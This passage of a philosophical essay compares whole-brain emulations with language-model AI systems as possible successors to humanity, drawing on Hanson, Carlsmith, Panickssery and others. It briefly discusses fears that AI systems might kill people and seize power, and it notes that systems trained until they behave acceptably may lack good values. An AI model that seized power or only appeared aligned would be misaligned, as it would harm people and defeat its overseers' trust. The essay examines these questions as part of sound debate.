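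Someone could also start the saved judge and introduce her to them. If they shocked her at first, that would be weak evidence that they were no longer human, because Terence would probably find us shocking too. It would be stronger evidence if she spent a month among them and still couldn't make a friend.

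## How emulations differ from AI systems as successors

Unlike an emulation, an AI system is not made by scanning a brain, so an AI successor would hold the place that humans now hold without being a model or descendant of any particular person. It could still seem more human than a late generation of emulations. The saved judge might get along better with an AI system than with her own remote descendants, since a language model can already discuss her rulings with her and suggest a better ending for the novelist's latest book.

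### What a language model inherits

A language model starts as a network with random connection strengths, or weights. Engineers repeatedly adjust the weights to make the model better at predicting the next word in an enormous collection of text. Then they train it further, rewarding answers that people rate highly and solutions that pass tests. The writing of millions of people shapes the weights, whereas an emulation's synaptic strengths would come from measurements of one brain.

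The difference between emulations and AI systems matters most for memory. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on AI safety strategy, estimates that describing a brain's 170 trillion synapses at 100 bits each would take about two petabytes. If a person wrote ten million words in her life, they would fill about 60 megabytes, less than a thirty-millionth of the brain data. Much of that data probably has more to do with balance or eyesight than with her past. But even a thousandth of it would be over 30,000 times what she wrote, and people rarely write down memories such as the smell of their grandmother's kitchen.

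An emulation would copy the circuits behind a person's fear of heights or attachment to a brother, even if that person never mentioned either. A language model learns from text how frightened people talk and what they tend to do next. It can behave in very human ways but may lack the drives that made people write as they did. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Alexander suggests that if people make art mostly to show off, AI systems with a different sense of individuality might not make any. He also suspects that music is a side effect of how human brains happen to work. If so, an emulation would inherit it.

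An emulation descends from one identifiable person, while a language model is trained on text from a vast number of people, and nobody could say how much each contributed to the result. In one respect this is fairer than Hanson's scenario, where only about one person in eight million founds a clan, since almost anyone who has posted online may have left some trace in a model. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that at a gathering of AI enthusiasts in New York, an unnamed researcher from a major AI company was content for humans to die out. He said the human spirit would in some sense live on because AI systems had been trained on human text. It would live on roughly as it does in a library, though a model can also answer questions and write new books.

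It can also be unclear how many successors there are. Alexander would be more willing to accept AI systems if they were clearly distinct individuals, and he isn't sure that millions of instances of one model would be more like a nation than a hive mind. Emulations have a milder version of this problem, since two copies of a person at least share a past as a single person, which two copies of a model don't. *A Structural Framework for Succession* (2026), which is mainly about AI systems that developers keep modifying, shows that if two descendants are interchangeable under some description, no rule based on that description can recognize one as the successor and reject the other. The judge and the novelist are interchangeable on their first morning, and so are two copies of a model before a company trains one for law and the other for fiction.

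Both kinds of mind are files that someone can save, copy and alter, but a language model is easier to alter on purpose. Developers normally make one by retraining, and the memo argues that researchers can see far more of a model's internal states than of a brain's. Small changes in brain chemistry can noticeably alter a person's character, so an engineer who wanted to make the judge a little more patient might change much else about her. In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, Hanson describes the brain as unusually well integrated and ordinary software as a set of separate modules. That contrast fits hand-written programs better than language models, whose weights aren't neatly divided into modules either. Still, developers can give a model a new manner in one round of training, and nobody has a comparable method for brains.

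### Hanson's two accounts of our legacy

In his 2016 essay *Human Legacies When Robots Rule the Earth*, Hanson asks how people today could influence a future in which machines do nearly all the work. He compares this to standing in a river and trying to affect someone miles downstream, when most splashes vanish along the way. For billions of years, the method that has worked most often is having offspring who have offspring of their own. Hanson suspects this works because the world keeps adjusting to whatever fills it, so filling it with things like you makes room for more of them later.

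Each emulation, or em, would come from one human, who could hope to influence it greatly, as could that human's parents and grandparents. Ems would also fit the positions that humans already hold. An emulated judge would know how a court works and expect a salary and colleagues, so courts wouldn't need to change much to employ her. Hanson expected other machines to fit less well. He guessed that a society of ordinary robots might be organized like our largest software systems, because what is efficient for people might not be efficient for robots.

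Hanson also thought that ems would soften a later handover to other machines. As ems learned to separate useful parts of their own brains, developers would build those parts into other robots, which would suit an economy already full of ems. *Ems Give Longer Human Legacy*, a blog post he later expanded into the essay, compares humans to an older Microsoft engineer in 1990 who wanted to influence the software of 2016. The engineer should have hoped that Microsoft's systems would stay dominant, because rivals would redesign everything from scratch. In this analogy, human minds are the old system and ordinary software is the new one, so people who want the future to resemble them for longer should hope that ems arrive first.

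"Longer" here means through more doublings of the economy. If the em era lasts one or two years and the economy doubles monthly, there would be 12 to 24 doublings, which would take 180 to 360 years at the current rate of one every fifteen years. The legacy is substantial by that measure, though short in calendar time. One reader of the post asked what lasting influence horses have had on transport that would be missing if people had gone straight from walking to cars. That is a good question for Hanson, since an intermediate stage can last for centuries and still leave little behind.

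By 2023, Hanson was making a much stronger claim about AI, calling future human-level AI systems "literally our descendants" in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*. He uses "genes" to mean whatever parts of us code for our behavior and that of our descendants, and says that most human genes in this sense have been in culture for at least ten thousand years. He argues that developers want AI systems that can share our world, so they are passing on tendencies to express and value things like laughter, friendship, law and liberty. AI systems that help build better ones will tend to pass these on again. Later, defending the word "descendant", he adds that AI systems are inheriting nearly everything in our culture that they can, and that encoding behavior in DNA was never going to last forever.

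The two accounts are consistent if descent only requires that one thing cause similar later things. Under that definition, emulations and AI systems can both be our descendants, and emulations can inherit more from us than AI systems can. The 2016 essay is about how much we pass on through each.

In 2016 Hanson expected engineers to copy features of the human mind into software only as far as they understood the brain, and they understood little of it. Engineers have since trained language models on what people had written without knowing how brains produced it. Hanson therefore had good reason to change his view of what AI systems would inherit. But the change also weakens his case for wanting emulations first, since a handover to machines that already share much of our culture should be less jarring than one to the robots he had in mind.

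The essays also differ in their advice. The 2016 essay gives people a reason to prefer successors who closely resemble them. The 2023 essay compares people who want to stop AI with people who would ban leaving Earth because space settlers might one day dominate. Hanson says that before space settlers exist, evolution gives people no general reason to be hostile to one kind of descendant, unless they expect their own descendants to do badly in space. That exception could cover most people alive, because nearly all of them can expect their children to do badly in competition with AI. A parent who applied the lesson of the river would prefer to fill the world with children first, emulations second and language models last.

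### Whether fears about AI values extend to emulations

Hanson thinks that people who fear AI are "othering" it, or treating it as an enemy because it is different. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs Hanson's argument in an essay from his series on otherness and control. In this reconstruction, people fear future AI systems more than future humans because they expect AI systems are more likely to kill people and seize power, and more likely to have values that would make the future nearly worthless. Hanson thinks neither expectation is true, so he attributes the extra fear to arbitrary loyalty to one's own group.

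Carlsmith answers that some differences are worth fearing. It is reasonable, for example, to keep someone who likes murder away from your children. He adds that even the people most worried about AI, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, don't mind that AI systems run on silicon and would care about a digital mind's welfare. His main objection is that Hanson too quickly infers that AI systems will have roughly human values from the fact that companies will train them to fit human jobs. An employee can do a job well without sharing any colleague's values. Carlsmith also thinks Hanson takes for granted that the law will still protect humans when AI systems hold most of the hard power.

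The objection about values has little force against a faithful emulation. The judge's values would be human, whatever job she did, because they came from Ruth's brain. The objection about power applies to her nearly as much as to an AI system, since a population of emulations that held most of the power would also have to choose to keep the law. One of Carlsmith's readers argues in Hanson's favor that AI systems needn't unite against humans, just as clever people don't unite against everyone else. Emulations might be even less likely to unite, because members of different clans would remember different families and countries, but each clan could be far more cohesive than any group of clever people.

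Hanson also argues that human values would change beyond recognition even without AI. Carlsmith replies that if we expected our descendants' values to make the future worthless, we would have reason to exert more control over it. Hanson often asks whether we are glad that the ancient Greeks didn't make us more Greek. We are, but almost any beings are glad that nobody replaced them with someone else, so Carlsmith proposes asking whether the Greeks themselves would be glad after thinking it over. Aristotle, for example, might come to agree with us about slavery. But Hanson denies that reasoning explains most changes in values, so he seems to accept a future that we would find horrifying even if we understood it fully. Carlsmith admits that he is still uncomfortable about controlling what future people value.

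After centuries of change, people could still ask the judge's saved emulation the question, which they cannot do with Aristotle. A language model trained only on texts from her time could also answer, but its answer would be a guess about what people like her would say.

*2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”* reprints Hanson's 2012 reply to a chapter by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who feared that machines might destroy what we value unless someone programmed them to preserve it. Hanson replaced "machines" with "descendants" in their warning to show that it would apply equally to powerful children with different values. In his view, faster change produces more conflict between overlapping generations, whatever the younger one is made of. He noted that Muehlhauser and Salamon seemed wary even of brain emulations, because these might have no clear "slot" for specifying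 good goals. He called people who would hold back progress until they could be sure of controlling values "value totalitarians".

Readers of the reprint replied that we also make nuclear weapons, and we don't treat them as children. One wrote that generations of humans have disagreed about gods and enemies, but not about whether to turn the Earth and everyone on it into computer hardware. Another thought Hanson had misread the chapter, which was about AI loosely inspired by brains. This reader thought Hanson's reply would be a good answer to someone who wanted to control emulations, but wrote that "AGI systems have a value loading problem and ems just don't." AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people, and the value loading problem is how to give such a system the values one intends.

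That seems right about a perfect emulation, since a scan that copied Ruth would copy her values too, but it is less clear for the first emulations people would actually make. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes a fictional company that turns to emulation after AI disasters in the 2030s. The company has emulated flies, mice and monkeys. It expects to get its first human emulation, Emma, working by trial and error, testing her in a high-security laboratory and adjusting her connectome and other settings. Some people in the story feel reassured because humans have mostly managed to teach human brains human values. A small group warns that emulations could threaten us as we threatened other hominids.

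Engineers who adjust an emulation until it behaves acceptably are doing roughly what developers do to a language model, and they may get good behavior without good values. The memo on AI strategy also warns that an upload might turn out to be "effectively drunk or insane", and that even a perfect copy of a trustworthy person might not stay trustworthy in circumstances no human has faced. Ruth's record as an honest judge, for example, doesn't show how she would act with a thousand copies of herself or the power to outthink a government.

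### Cases between an emulation and an AI system

Some successors would be hard to classify as either emulations or AI systems. Suppose that nobody scanned Ruth, but a company trained a language model on her letters, rulings and phone calls until even her brother couldn't tell it from her. The model would have to invent whatever the records left out. Since the company would start from a general model, the imitation's ancestors would include not only Ruth but also the many anonymous people whose writing trained that model.

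An AI system that imitates Ruth depends on her only through her records. Suppose she broke a blue cup at the age of six and never told anyone. A faithful emulation might remember the cup, but the imitation would be the same if the cup had been green or had never existed. The imitation therefore descends from her psychologically to some extent, as a devoted pupil might, but much less than an emulation does.

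The memo discusses a closer case, which it calls a distilled emulation. Someone runs a full emulation of Ruth and then trains a less compute-intensive neural network to imitate it. If the brain divides neatly into regions, the network could learn from the spikes that pass between them. If not, it would have to learn from what the emulation says and does, which contains far less information. Imitating Ruth's next few seconds might take fairly little compute. To capture how she would change her mind over several years, the trainers might need to run the emulation through those years, perhaps many times. A distilled Ruth could answer questions that the real Ruth never addressed in writing, because the trainers could ask the emulation. Whether it would also keep the blue cup depends on whether anything in training involved the cup.

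*Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a 2014 discussion of Bostrom's book on superintelligence, notes that a low-fidelity emulation might be humanlike without being a copy of any particular person. Such a mind might be made by averaging many brain scans. It would have human fears and a human sense of humor, but no childhood, and nobody could claim it as a relative. If belonging to humanity depends on having a roughly human mind and human ancestry, this emulation has a fair claim to belong, and a better one than a language model that only writes as people do.

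Hanson's robots with parts from emulated brains might keep even less. An AI system that used Ruth's visual cortex to recognize faces would have something of hers, but it wouldn't be her descendant, just as a patient with a pig's heart valve isn't a descendant of the pig. A part that stored her memories would matter more, provided that the rest of the system used them as memories and didn't just look things up in them. The reading group adds that an AI built from only a few insights about the brain could be very unlike a human. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* considers this the more likely result of such research. It argues that solving emulation completely would be wonderful, but solving anywhere from 5% to 95% of it would be quite bad, because getting useful capabilities out of the brain is much easier than getting a person out of it.

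### Which came first

Hanson's preference for emulations was easier to act on when he thought they would come first. In 2016 he expected the technology for emulations within roughly a century, and other machines that could do almost all jobs in two to four centuries. He got the second figure by asking experienced AI researchers how far their own subfields had moved toward human ability in the previous twenty years. They typically said 5% to 10% of the way, and at that pace the whole distance takes 200 to 400 years. He trusted this estimate more than the researchers' direct forecasts of thirty or forty years because it relied on what they knew best.

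Hanson later became more confident. In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, he gave an 80% chance that his book would be a useful guide to the world soon after ems became as cheap as human workers, and offered to bet on it at even odds. He also argued that one team was very unlikely to "invent" AGI through a few key insights, a scenario he called "pretty crazy", and that people worried about AI could wait for clearer signs of trouble.

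Hanson's forecast about AI has held up badly. Belkin points out in *Lena, or the road not taken* (2026) that AI systems already match or exceed the uploaded workers of science fiction at many of the tasks the stories give them, such as translation, writing reports and developing software. Nobody has yet emulated a whole fruit fly, let alone a mouse. The researchers Hanson asked may have judged their past progress correctly, but he had to assume that the pace would stay the same. Instead, by Belkin's account, engineers ran methods much like those of 2000 on a vastly larger scale. Hanson can still say that no single team invented AGI alone, since several companies have advanced more or less together. He expected plenty of work to be left for ems for that reason, but it now gives them little protection from competition with AI.

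Specialists had disagreed for some time about whether emulations or AI would come first. According to the 2014 reading group, Bostrom and Vincent Müller ran a survey asking which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. Brain emulation was included by 46% of participants at AGI conferences, but by none among the 100 most-cited authors in AI.

According to the memo, emulation should arrive after AGI, probably by at least a year, even if superhuman AI does all the work that doesn't involve handling tissue. Neurons in a dish take months to mature, and a cautious team would emulate a mouse before destroying a human brain. Each emulation would need about 20,000 high-end AI chips, costing around $40,000 an hour, or $350 million a year. It would run at no more than about five times human speed, compared with the thousand times that Hanson assumed for a typical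 em. Cheaper methods may come along, but hardware improvements would make AI cheaper too.

At these prices nobody would hire an emulation to do ordinary work. Belkin hopefully concludes that nobody will force uploads to work either, because digital slavery became obsolete before it was possible. The lack of demand also changes who would be emulated. Employers would have no reason to pick the thousand most productive originals, and there may never be a billion copies of anyone. The people scanned would more likely be those who wanted to outlive their bodies and could pay for it. They might be very few, and they would probably be no more docile than other wealthy people.

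Emulations would also lose most of the influence Hanson hoped for if they arrived after AI systems. Courts and companies would already have adapted to AI, and the judge's old job might no longer exist. In terms of the Microsoft example, her mind would be an old program made to run on a new machine.

### What emulations test in the argument over AI succession

Emulations may matter less as a forecast now, but they can still help show why someone objects to AI successors. The objection has become more pressing because some people in the AI industry openly want such successors. According to Vox, Dan Faggella, who organized a New York gathering, asked whether humanity is the best carrier for the "flame" of consciousness. He contrasted this with questions that would "tie all of our moral aspirations eternally to 23 chromosomes". He implies that people who want humanity to continue are attached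 to its DNA.

An emulation would preserve a human mind without human genes, so it can help test whether people reject AI successors because AIs lack those genes. If someone rejects AI successors but would accept emulations, genes aren't the reason. People who reject both might care about genes, but they could also care about living bodies or doubt that a computer can feel anything.

| Reason for rejecting AI successors | Does it also count against emulations? |
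|---|---|
| They have no human DNA | Yes |
| They have no living human body | Yes |
| Computers feel nothing | Yes |
| They carry on no particular person's memories | No |
| Their values may be alien | Not at first, if the scan is faithful |
| Humans would no longer decide what happens | Only if emulations don't count as human |

In *Why I am not a successionist*, Nina Panickssery grants that it would be hard to justify a definition of value that required "biological meat-humans". She objects to successionism because she prefers her own kind, just as she prefers her family to strangers with similar traits and wouldn't agree to have her relatives sterilized to make way for kinder people. She can accept very gradual change in which each generation comes from the last and endorses the next, which is roughly how we evolved from apes. It would have been different if the apes had raised llamas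 for meat, and the llamas had become clever and good, peacefully sterilized the apes and taken over the planet.

She then considers uploading. She thinks it might be fine if a computer ran her and her family at enormous speed and their descendants later came out to repopulate the world. The uploads would have to be faithful and their lives equally real. Every generation in between would also have to live in full, because she values her children for more than their ability to produce grandchildren. Her objection to AI therefore doesn't seem to be about what minds are made of.

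Her example isn't quite a clean test, though, because an accurate simulation of a family that keeps having children and evolving would have to include their genes, at least as data. The descendants who come out to repopulate the world would presumably have bodies too. We would learn more by asking her about the judge's clan, which has no genes in any form and grows only by copying. If she accepted the clan too, then she values a line of people who each come from someone she could have known. If she didn't, Faggella would be partly right about her, although caring about one's own family line is very different from worshipping chromosomes.

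*Alignment and succession*, a 2026 essay from the blog No Set Gauge, distinguishes two things successionists might want: for AI systems to make the decisions, and for them to replace humans as the beings whose experiences matter. Emulations could do either. A council of emulated judges could govern living humans, or emulations could inhabit a world with no living humans in it. Whether humans would have given anything up depends on whether emulations are human, and, as Sauchelli complains, writers on existential risk rarely define "humanity".

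The essay compares successionists to someone offering to replace a forest with plastic plants that are greener and more varied than real ones. Much like Williams, it defends a kind of "territoriality", under which people may defend their own line of descent without proving that it is the best one. A commenter objected that AI systems could claim the same right and take everything. The principle also must specify whose territory it is. A clan of emulations could use the same argument to defend its line, and a human who wanted to exclude the clan would have to explain what made it an intruder.

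In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), Jan Kulveit argues that successionist ideas spread partly because they are comforting. People dread becoming obsolete and want to be on the winning side, so it helps to believe that the winners deserve to win. He may be right, but a comforting belief can still be true. The same suspicion should also apply to emulation, which offers its supporters the greater comfort of not dying.

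Others wouldn't draw the line where Panickssery does. One commenter on *Alignment and succession* feels no more attached to humans 10,000 years from now than to a civilization of AI systems, since neither is likely to share the commenter's values. Another imagines people getting to know an AI so compassionate and poetic that they prefer it to any children they might have, and say, "I'll let him continue as my descendant". People have long chosen heirs outside their families, and an AI that had spent forty years with someone might well have taken on their jokes and opinions. It would be a descendant in Hanson's sense, and that person would have shaped it more than they shape an ordinary language model. But an emulation would remember being that person, while the AI would remember them as a friend, and most of it would have existed before they met.
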